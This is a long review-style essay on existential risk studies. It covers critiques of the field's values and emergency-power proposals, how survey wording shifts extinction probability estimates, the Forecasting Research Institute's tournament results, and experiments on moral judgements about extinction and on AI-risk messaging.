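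Two surveys offer limited evidence of how unusual these values are. In one, cited by Cremer and Kemp, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Neither figure shows how many members of the public would accept the ideas if someone explained them. Cremer and Kemp also say that an unrepresentative view can be right, but they argue that it is risky for a whole field to rely on one such view when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

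### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. The sample questions in this table are illustrations.

| Field | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Would it be bad if humanity died out peacefully? |
| Existential ethics | Is a billion years without new technology a good future? |
| Catastrophic risk | How likely is a war that kills a tenth of humanity? |
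| Extinction risk | Could anyone survive the nuclear winter that followed? |

A total utilitarian and someone who cares only about people alive today could work together on the last two questions without settling the first two. They could also publish a probability of extinction that readers wouldn't confuse with a probability of losing humanity's potential. The Australian minister confused the two when using Ord's one in six.

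Permanent tyranny is harder to place because it might kill nobody, so it belongs on a list of risks only if someone decides that it is bad enough. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories would reject. Such a list would keep extinction and the worst tyrannies but would probably drop technological stagnation. Values would still affect the scientific half, because somebody has to choose which loss to rank threats by. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and ask researchers to state theirs.

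They also want the public to have a say. Citizens' assemblies would discuss which futures people want and examine proposals for reducing risk, which a wider group of citizens would then have to approve. Häggström makes a similar demand about superintelligence.

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for this. The future of the species concerns everyone. Groups whose members think differently can solve problems more accurately than groups of similar experts. And voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill them. As an example, they quote Bostrom's statement that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than saving a billion lives. They doubt that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for such a reduction.

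This is not quite fair to Bostrom. He begins his sentence with "One might consequently argue", words that Cremer and Kemp leave out, and he compares two ways of helping people without proposing to kill anyone. But total utilitarianism alone gives no reason to treat killing a billion people differently from failing to save a billion, so a reader who accepts it needs another principle to rule out the sacrifice.

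The main weakness of the democratic proposal is that future people can't vote, and neither can foreigners in a national election. An assembly might choose cheap energy now and leave later generations with the danger. That is a reason to appoint someone to speak for those who are absent, but it doesn't show that a small group of philosophers and donors would represent them better.

### Atrocities that humanity can "endure"

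Bostrom's 2002 grid classes even the world wars as endurable and genocide as only a local disaster. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that this comes dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples to keep a definition consistent, since some part of humanity always survives.

The chapter also argues that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition. It quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. People who commit genocide try to remove certain ways of being human from the Earth forever, which seems close to the permanent destruction of potential.

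Naming a class of the most severe events does not belittle the events outside it. A legal code that reserves the word "genocide" for attempts to destroy a people doesn't imply that other massacres are unimportant. *Endgame Philosophy* itself says that Bostrom isn't denying historical suffering. The complaint applies more strongly to the judgements he attached to the class. His phrase "mere ripples" is dismissive, and in 2013 he warned against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Someone who works to prevent genocide could accept the definition of existential risk and still object to that ranking.

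The argument from Arendt exposes a gap in Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss of potential to be "drastic" but doesn't specify how large that is. Destroying one people and its language is a permanent loss to humanity, but most of humanity's future may remain. In MacAskill and Assadi's terms, it is a trajectory change, so a framework that grades permanent losses could give it great weight without classifying it as an existential catastrophe.

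Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, doubts that anyone can tell in advance which disasters are endurable and which are terminal. Bostrom gave the thinning of the ozone layer as his example of an endurable risk. But Burton thinks the damage might have led to an existential catastrophe if nobody had noticed the ozone hole, or if the 1987 Montreal Protocol against the chemicals responsible had failed. The endurable disaster and the terminal one would then have been two stages of the same process, and dealing with the first would have prevented the second.

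Burton agrees that a catastrophe affecting all future generations would be considerably worse than one affecting many people now, but he disagrees about how to act on that belief. Bostrom hopes that the peace, environmental and human-rights movements will take up existential risk. Burton thinks they are more likely to do so if the harms they already fight count as part of the problem. He argues that asking them to put those harms aside would be "hopelessly impractical", especially for groups still struggling to be recognised as fully human.

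### Whose world has already ended

Postcolonial critics, who study how colonial rule still shapes power and ideas, object to treating the end of the world as something that has never happened. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. Many peoples also lost their land, governments and languages. A history of humanity as a whole can leave out these losses, though they don't contradict Bostrom's claim that existential risk is mostly a modern problem, because humanity survived elsewhere.

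Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar whom *Endgame Philosophy* discusses, points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. He has called the present "our ancestors' dystopia now". Joo and Sudhinaraset, who quote the phrase in their introduction to a journal issue on planetary catastrophe, argue that panic about the end of the world was based on the assumption that it would be the end of the "first world".

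Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue in a 2020 article in *International Relations* that writers who warn about "the end of the world" usually have one particular world in mind, dominated by white people and Western institutions. They also argue that these writers' plans for recovery would rebuild that world's hierarchies. On this reading, it matters who would be in charge after a catastrophe as well as whether anyone survived.

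Extinction would be no less bad for a people that has already survived one catastrophe. Their descendants would die with everyone else, and so would the languages and traditions they have kept. The postcolonial reading is therefore a poor argument for ignoring extinction, but it suggests changes in how people study and prevent it. Communities that rebuilt after losing most of their members are some of the best evidence about recovery. And saying that "humanity" endangers itself obscures the fact that a few governments and companies control most of the dangerous technology, so a funder who accepts that framing may spend too little on holding them to account.

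### What would be bad about extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres, now one of the field's harshest critics, once used the framing that Cremer and Kemp criticise. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes Torres's earlier definition of an existential risk as anything that permanently stops people from using a large part of the universe's "negentropy" (roughly, its usable energy) to create astronomical amounts of what they value.

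In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, when nobody exists. The process could involve billions of violent deaths, or none if everyone freely decided not to have children. Parfit and Bostrom think much or most of the loss lies in being extinct. Torres is more sympathetic to the view that the badness lies entirely in how humanity goes extinct. On that view, a voluntary and painless end might not be a tragedy.

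On either view, most of the threats on Ord's list would be terrible. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, even if future people counted for nothing. People can also want to prevent extinction without being transhumanists or utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, and others who value humanity's survival without valuing a larger number of future lives.

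People can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about priorities. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes a view on which extinction is bad mainly because everyone now alive would die. Someone who holds this view would think a disaster that killed nearly everyone was almost as bad as extinction. The view therefore supports concern about extinction but not the special status that Parfit and Bostrom give it.

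### Emergency powers

A danger to survival can make ordinary law look too slow. Governments then take exceptional powers, with less oversight from courts and legislatures, and sometimes keep them after the danger has passed. Cremer and Kemp call this the "Stomp Reflex". Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them.

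Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent because they came with a real threat of global catastrophe. The American government responded with more military secrecy and gave the president alone the power to order a launch. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for severity. This finding is suggestive, but governments may take more powers in disasters that are worse in ways the adjustment misses.

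Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a dangerous technology, and this leads him to discuss surveillance of everyone on Earth. Cremer and Kemp quote the policy summary of his 2019 paper, which says that such a system might have to exist before anyone invents the technology. A defender can reply that Bostrom is describing what would be necessary if such a technology were possible. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the argument in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk and a magazine article, so readers may reasonably take it as advice.

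The timing is the most worrying part of the proposal. A government that must act before an invention exists cannot wait for evidence that the danger is real. It would also be unclear when to switch the cameras off, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that surveillance had worked or that it was unnecessary.

In 2002 Bostrom argued that if a country decides to develop a technology that could cause extinction, against the wishes of other countries, the decision alone should count as an act of aggression and could justify a pre-emptive attack. *Endgame Philosophy* describes a hypothetical case in which several powers act on this argument at once, each citing a different emergency. Cremer and Kemp credit Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer with the general worry that almost any action can seem justified if it improves the odds of an astronomically valuable future.

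#### Security for humankind

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem legitimate. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) thought that human-made threats to humanity do belong under security, but warned that treating them as matters of national security could make them worse. A country that protects itself with more nuclear weapons, for instance, increases the danger to everyone. He proposed "existential security" instead, which would protect humankind through means that include mutual restraint and resilience, and would rely on both states and global institutions to act.

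Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first serious attempts to connect existential risk with theories of security, but they doubt that he can replace the nation with humankind and keep the rest of the logic unchanged. Modern security practices developed around states, whose governments can decide when an emergency exists, but humankind has no government. Whoever claims to act for humankind also decides what it needs, and Hobson and Corry fear that this role would fall to "a global security elite" working through existing inequalities between countries.

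They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an army at the border, is direct and close, but a risk may be only a condition that makes future harm possible. Wars end, but such conditions will always exist, so security measures against risks could spread into every part of life and never stop. Bostrom's surveillance system has the same problem.

Their argument identifies a danger in the framing but does not show that the danger outweighs the benefits. Speaking for humankind can also restrain powerful states. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, uses the idea this way to criticise the liberal international order for maintaining the nuclear order while the danger of nuclear war remains. And governments dealt with the ozone hole through a treaty, without suspending anyone's rights. *Apocalypse from Below* notes that some political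 theorists have begun to defend apocalyptic politics against critics who consider it inherently dangerous.

Democratic approval offers only partial protection, since elected politicians passed the Patriot Act. It would help to give any exceptional measure an expiry date, as MacAskill and Assadi suggest for major treaties, and to require evidence before renewing it. A funder who takes the worry seriously should also count the chance of abuse against a measure when comparing, say, global surveillance with better vaccines. Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk". In the summary added to the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe the response risk that the field itself creates as an existential risk, so even the field's critics find the concept of existential risk useful.

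### Objections to ideas and objections to people

Some of these criticisms are about the people who study existential risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that technology billionaires pay for much of the research. This is a good reason to worry about who would have power if governments adopted the field's advice. But where researchers work and who funds them have no bearing on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, or on whether Parfit was right about the last 1% of deaths.

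Hanson's dispute with two critics shows how a reading of a text can become an accusation against its author. In a 2008 chapter about surviving a global disaster, Hanson suggested it might make sense to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would need the discipline to wait inside until it was safe to leave. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson says Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he "quite literally" proposed imprisoning and enslaving people of colour to restore white society. He replied that he had meant hiring skilled people with their consent, and that he didn't much care about their race.

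The quoted passage from Hanson's chapter doesn't mention force or race, so the charge of slavery goes well beyond it. But it doesn't mention consent or pay either, and "stock" is a word for supplies. A fair criticism would be that Hanson considered what these people could do for humanity's survival and forgot to ask what they might want. Whether refuges are worth building doesn't depend on his intentions, but on what they cost and how many catastrophes they would help people survive.

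Researchers' backgrounds matter when their judgement is itself the evidence. Anyone can check an argument with stated premises, but Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI rests largely on his own judgement. If most of the people making such estimates have similar training, friends and funders, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

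## Surveys: how wording changes probability estimates

Survey estimates of a probability can depend heavily on how researchers ask for it, so asking many people is not necessarily safer than trusting one philosopher's estimate. A dramatic example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts and skilled forecasters estimated global risks and tried to change each other's minds, and the institute put some of the same questions to the public.

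The report released in July 2023 with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a survey of 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause extinction by then. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

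The new answers were lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. By this measure, extinction is among the world's worst problems at the higher estimate and a minor one at the lower.

The estimate for AI relative to all causes of extinction changed much less. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the second. The choice of method could therefore determine whether extinction deserves more money than malaria, but make little difference to how a funder divides money among extinction risks. However, medians from two surveys are weak evidence for this.

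### Why the answers moved

Most percentages people see, such as the chance of rain or of an election win, lie between 1 and 99. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans in July 2018, fits this explanation. When people typed in the percentage chance of extinction in the next 100 years, 20% answered zero and 12% answered 1%, but only 4% gave an answer in between.

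Someone can give a probability well above 1% and mean it as reassurance. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

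A scale based on reference events offers far more very low values than a percentage scale. Next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, 1 in 20 looks enormous. But people can use the new scale as crudely as the old one. Karger said that when the institute removed the rarest reference events, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have misjudged the probability, or they may only have meant that it was very low.

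The switch from percentages to odds probably also had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a "5%" chance as less risky than "1 in 20", so they would have to pick a lower probability to express the same small worry in odds. The institute changed the format and added the reference events together, so its survey can't be used to measure each effect separately. A reader of the announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group the rare events in percentages and another group odds with only common events, such as a die landing on five.

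None of this shows that the lower answers are better, though reference events do sometimes help. When asked for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning deaths, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger could check her answer against death records, but nobody can check an extinction estimate that way.

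### Whether experts would move too

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's own participants. Most of the experts had already formed careful views about the risks. The superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, were used to working with probabilities.

That seems likely, but an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude can still matter. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Wording that lowered this estimate by only three orders of magnitude would make it about 1 in 260,000. The response scale can also affect the answers of subject experts. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which cancer specialists marked several probabilities on a single line and appeared to space out their marks partly to look neat.

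As of September 2024, Karger said, the institute had not tried the reference events on either group. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was testing methods on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, though Karger warned that these results might not hold up.

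Other proposals are meant to make small numbers easier to handle. A reader's comment in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking people for the order of magnitude first and then letting them narrow it down. *The Improbability Scale* replaces a probability p with −log₁₀(p), so 5% becomes 1.3, the yearly chance of being struck by lightning becomes 5.4, and 1 in 15 million becomes 7.2. People could then tell one in a million from one in ten million as easily as 6 from 7, though their beliefs may not be that precise.

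### Smaller changes of wording

The 2018 American survey also tested whether estimates changed when people were asked if humans will "go extinct" or "be wiped out". The second phrase sounds more violent, but the answers did not differ significantly. However, the answers varied widely, with a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the next 100 years. With about 200 people per wording, the survey could easily have missed a difference of three or four points.

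The answer options seem to matter more. In a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four countries, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". In that survey, 24% of people put the risk of extinction within 100 years at 50% or higher, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own number. The samples differed too, so the options may not explain the whole gap. In Spencer Greenberg's 2017 surveys, two samples of over 200 people had medians of 1% and 0.00001%, even though they answered the same question about the next 50 years with the same options.

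Comparing estimates across time horizons raises a different problem. The medians in 2018 were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 and 20% for 500. Taken literally, these imply a risk of 1% in the first half-century, about 4% in the second and about 2% in each one after that, which looks like a mild "time of perils", a period of temporarily higher risk. A simpler explanation is that respondents chose round numbers.

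### What people name without a list

A survey can avoid numbers by asking what might cause extinction. From 31 July to 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list of suggestions, the three things they considered "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" within a century. It weighted the answers to match the population and compared them with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people picked up to three threats from a list.

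| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war (2024: also other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People chose AI almost twice as often when it was on the list, even though respondents in the YouGov poll seem to have picked only about two threats each. Some people may find extinction from AI plausible but not think of it unprompted, or may worry that they will look silly if they name it.

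Climate change came first in 2024 partly because of how the researchers grouped the answers. When they combined nuclear weapons with war in general, 75% of people had named at least one of these, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together. The percentages also measure how many people named a threat, not how likely they thought it was, so climate change would score 100% even if everyone named it third.

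### Horizon, definition and respondents

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Bridget Williams and the institute report that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The medians below, published by Rose Hadshar and the institute, date from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

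| Threat and respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

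Superforecasters rate nuclear war as more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe on every time horizon. For extinction, they rate nuclear war as ten times as likely a cause as AI by 2030, but AI as three times as likely as nuclear war by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. A government planning for the next few years and a philosopher thinking about the century could use the same forecasts to justify opposite priorities.

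Both orders differ from the British one. Hadshar's list has no separate entry for climate change, the threat Britons named most often, so we can't tell where the forecasters would have placed it. Specialists also disagree. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

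The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts were volunteers, so self-selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and cash prizes for persuasive arguments.

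In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute extended the question to the next 1,000 years and included other disasters, such as AI killing half of humanity, the worried group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

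The wording of a question about money can also change how people rank the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. When the institute asked them at the end of the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending on catastrophic risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first. They may have thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total but that AI had received too little so far.

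The Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference in 2008, and their answers gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post, uses that figure alongside one from the 2007 Stern Review on climate change, a 0.1% annual extinction risk, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. The Stern figure was an assumption for an economic model, but readers who see the two numbers side by side could easily take them for independent measurements of the same thing.

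### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. There are no past cases of extinction from AI and no agreed theory of it, so forecasters have only their judgement, and nobody can check its accuracy.

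The forecasters' record so far doesn't answer this objection. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and skill at two-year questions may not carry over to 2100. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a little more encouraging. It examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. But several countries had already acquired them, so those forecasters had precedents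 to learn from.

Karger replies that decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway. A legislature that holds hearings on extinction from AI already assumes that the risk is large enough to matter, and without a number nobody can see how large or dispute the estimate. Vague language can also mislead, as in an example from Jeffrey Friedman, a scholar of government. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) likewise found, in an experiment with 1,202 people, that numbers conveyed intended probabilities better than words alone.

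These examples show that numbers are good at communicating a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the judgement itself is poor, and a bad estimate may get more trust than it deserves when it is stated clearly. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since one can publish a forecast to expose a disagreement without using it to set a budget.

Unreliable probability estimates can distort cost-benefit calculations more than rankings of threats. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its present level, and a government values each life at $10 million. If the risk is 5%, the programme is worth $4 trillion. If it is 1 in 15 million, the programme is worth about $5 million. No government should base a budget on a method that gives both answers. Rankings are less sensitive to this problem when the same people estimate every threat in the same format,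 because a tendency to overestimate would affect all the estimates, though perhaps not equally.

Some policies don't depend on the exact probability. Karger suspects that people whose estimates of the risk from AI differ tenfold might still support the same liability rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But a global ban on superintelligence, or surveillance of everyone on Earth, would be hard to justify if the risk were 1 in 30 million and much easier if it were 3%. A government that rejects such a measure without naming a probability has still made a judgement about the risk, and voters are less likely to find out what it was.

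## Experiments on concern, moral judgement and support for action

Someone can raise their estimate of a risk without caring more about it, or care more without being willing to pay for prevention. Experiments can separate these steps. They change the metaphor, the narrative (a story about what the danger is and where it comes from), or the definition of the loss.

### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

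In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the Oxford researchers Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's claim that most people do not see the last step to extinction as the greater loss. Their main sample was 1,251 British adults. A control group compared three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best then judged whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was greater. Only 23% of them chose the step from 80% to 100%, a judgement the researchers call finding extinction uniquely bad.

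Four other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people but killed nobody. A "reminder" version asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and noted that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived but none if everyone died. A "utopia" version said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way".

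The researchers repeated the full experiment with 855 Americans and part of it with 196 Oxford students. They also gave part of it to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
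| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The American sterilisation result could be due to chance, but the other increases among the public were too large to be explained that way. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future unless something draws their attention to it.

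The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, about a sixth of the British sample. If those people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British shares become 19% in the control group, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the utopia, so the pattern doesn't depend on excluding them.

This experiment mostly tests the effect of defining the loss differently. The reminder comes closest to changing only the emphasis, but it also adds information, because some people in the control group may have doubted that the survivors could recover. It also directs people's attention, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The utopia version shows that people care how good the future would be, but it changes the facts of the case, so a campaigner couldn't get the same result just by describing an ordinary future more warmly.

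Among people committed to the cause, 86% gave this answer, which shows that it is associated with real commitment. But many of them had probably already come across Parfit's argument, so the result can't show whether the judgement led to the commitment or the other way round.

People can support prevention without sharing Parfit's view. In a separate sample, 183 Americans rated how strongly extinction needs to be prevented at 6.0 out of 7 on average. They also rated work on extinction risk as somewhat more important to fund than areas such as education and health care. However, the survey was about extinction, which makes it easy to rate extinction highly. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies of people's priorities, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction,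 but thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the top priority. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

The American and Oxford studies are replications by the original team, and Caviola also worked on the later project. A replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster by Coleman, Caviola and two colleagues, people preferred a long future with a million people at a time to a shorter one with more people at once. This adds a reason to think that people value more than the welfare of those who are alive.

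### A game with an extinction event

In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people play 100 rounds of a game for small sums of real money, rather than answer questions about hypothetical catastrophes. In each round, players chose between a safe gamble with a 50% chance of winning 1p and a risky one with a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction". After extinction, a picture of a piggy bank turned into a mushroom cloud and the player could earn nothing more. In one version, played by 90 people, players kept what they had already won, while in the other, played by 67, they lost that too. The experiment therefore compares two definitions of the loss, one covering only the future and the other covering the past as well.

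For players who keep their winnings, the best strategy follows from the same reasoning as Thorstad's constant-risk model. Gambling adds 4.25p to the expected winnings from the current round but lowers expected later winnings by 5%. Playing safe is therefore better while the rest of the game is worth more than 85p, which is true until 44 rounds remain. The best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble in every round, although only one player in ten would survive to the end. Players who could lose all their winnings should instead take more risks early, when they have little to lose, than later.

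Players gambled less when extinction would take everything they had won. The researchers estimate that 10% of these players gambled at round 50, compared with 47% of those who would keep their winnings. When extinction took everything, 57% of players survived to the end, compared with 67% under the best strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. When players kept their winnings, 23% survived, compared with 10% under the best strategy, so Maier and colleagues conclude that these players were too cautious.

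That conclusion holds for the game as a whole, but at round 50 the best choice was still to play safe, and nearly half of these players gambled. They seem to have taken too many risks while most of the game was still ahead of them and too few once there was less to lose. This fits only loosely with the neglect of the future in the moral judgement experiments, because the players knew exactly how many rounds were left and would bear the whole loss themselves, which was about a pound. A generation deciding how much risk to impose on later ones doesn't know how much future remains and bears only part of the loss.

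### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics say that warnings about AI and extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first sampled 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. People read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose was similar across groups.

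Headlines about existential risk from AI made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In February, the headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

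In the May experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In June, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. That rules out a large fall in concern but not a small one.

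The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes a person stop worrying about bias or job losses. But a person can rate two problems at nine out of ten, while a newspaper has limited space and a grant for work on hostile AI can't also pay for an audit of hiring software. If a newspaper that runs ten stories about AI a week replaces three about current harms with three about extinction, current harms get less coverage even if every reader stays just as worried about them.

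The length of exposure also matters, since people answered minutes after reading five headlines, whereas the public debate has lasted years. Lobbyists, editors and ministers also have more influence over policy than the average respondent, and a company might prefer hearings about distant dangers to rules about its present products. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also distinguishes individual concern from institutional attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that argument requires records of what institutions did rather than surveys of readers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the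 expense of present ones.

### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, to find which would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and the weakest of four messages each time.

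Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score. The abstract says it came last in every demographic group, but the results section says it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose prevents them from praising every message, but it makes the scores only relative. The ranking would look the same whether all 18 messages inspired people to act or none did. Participants also didn't have to sign anything, so the scores don't show whether they would act. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

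Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak result for extinction to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of comparable personal experience, but their test can't distinguish between these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well though they also concern mass death, which suggests that being abstract may weaken a message more than being frightening does. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports another experiment, in which stories about AI harming an identifiable person raised concern more than statistical ones did, apparently because they were more vivid, but an existential catastrophe has no identifiable victims until it is too late to prevent it.

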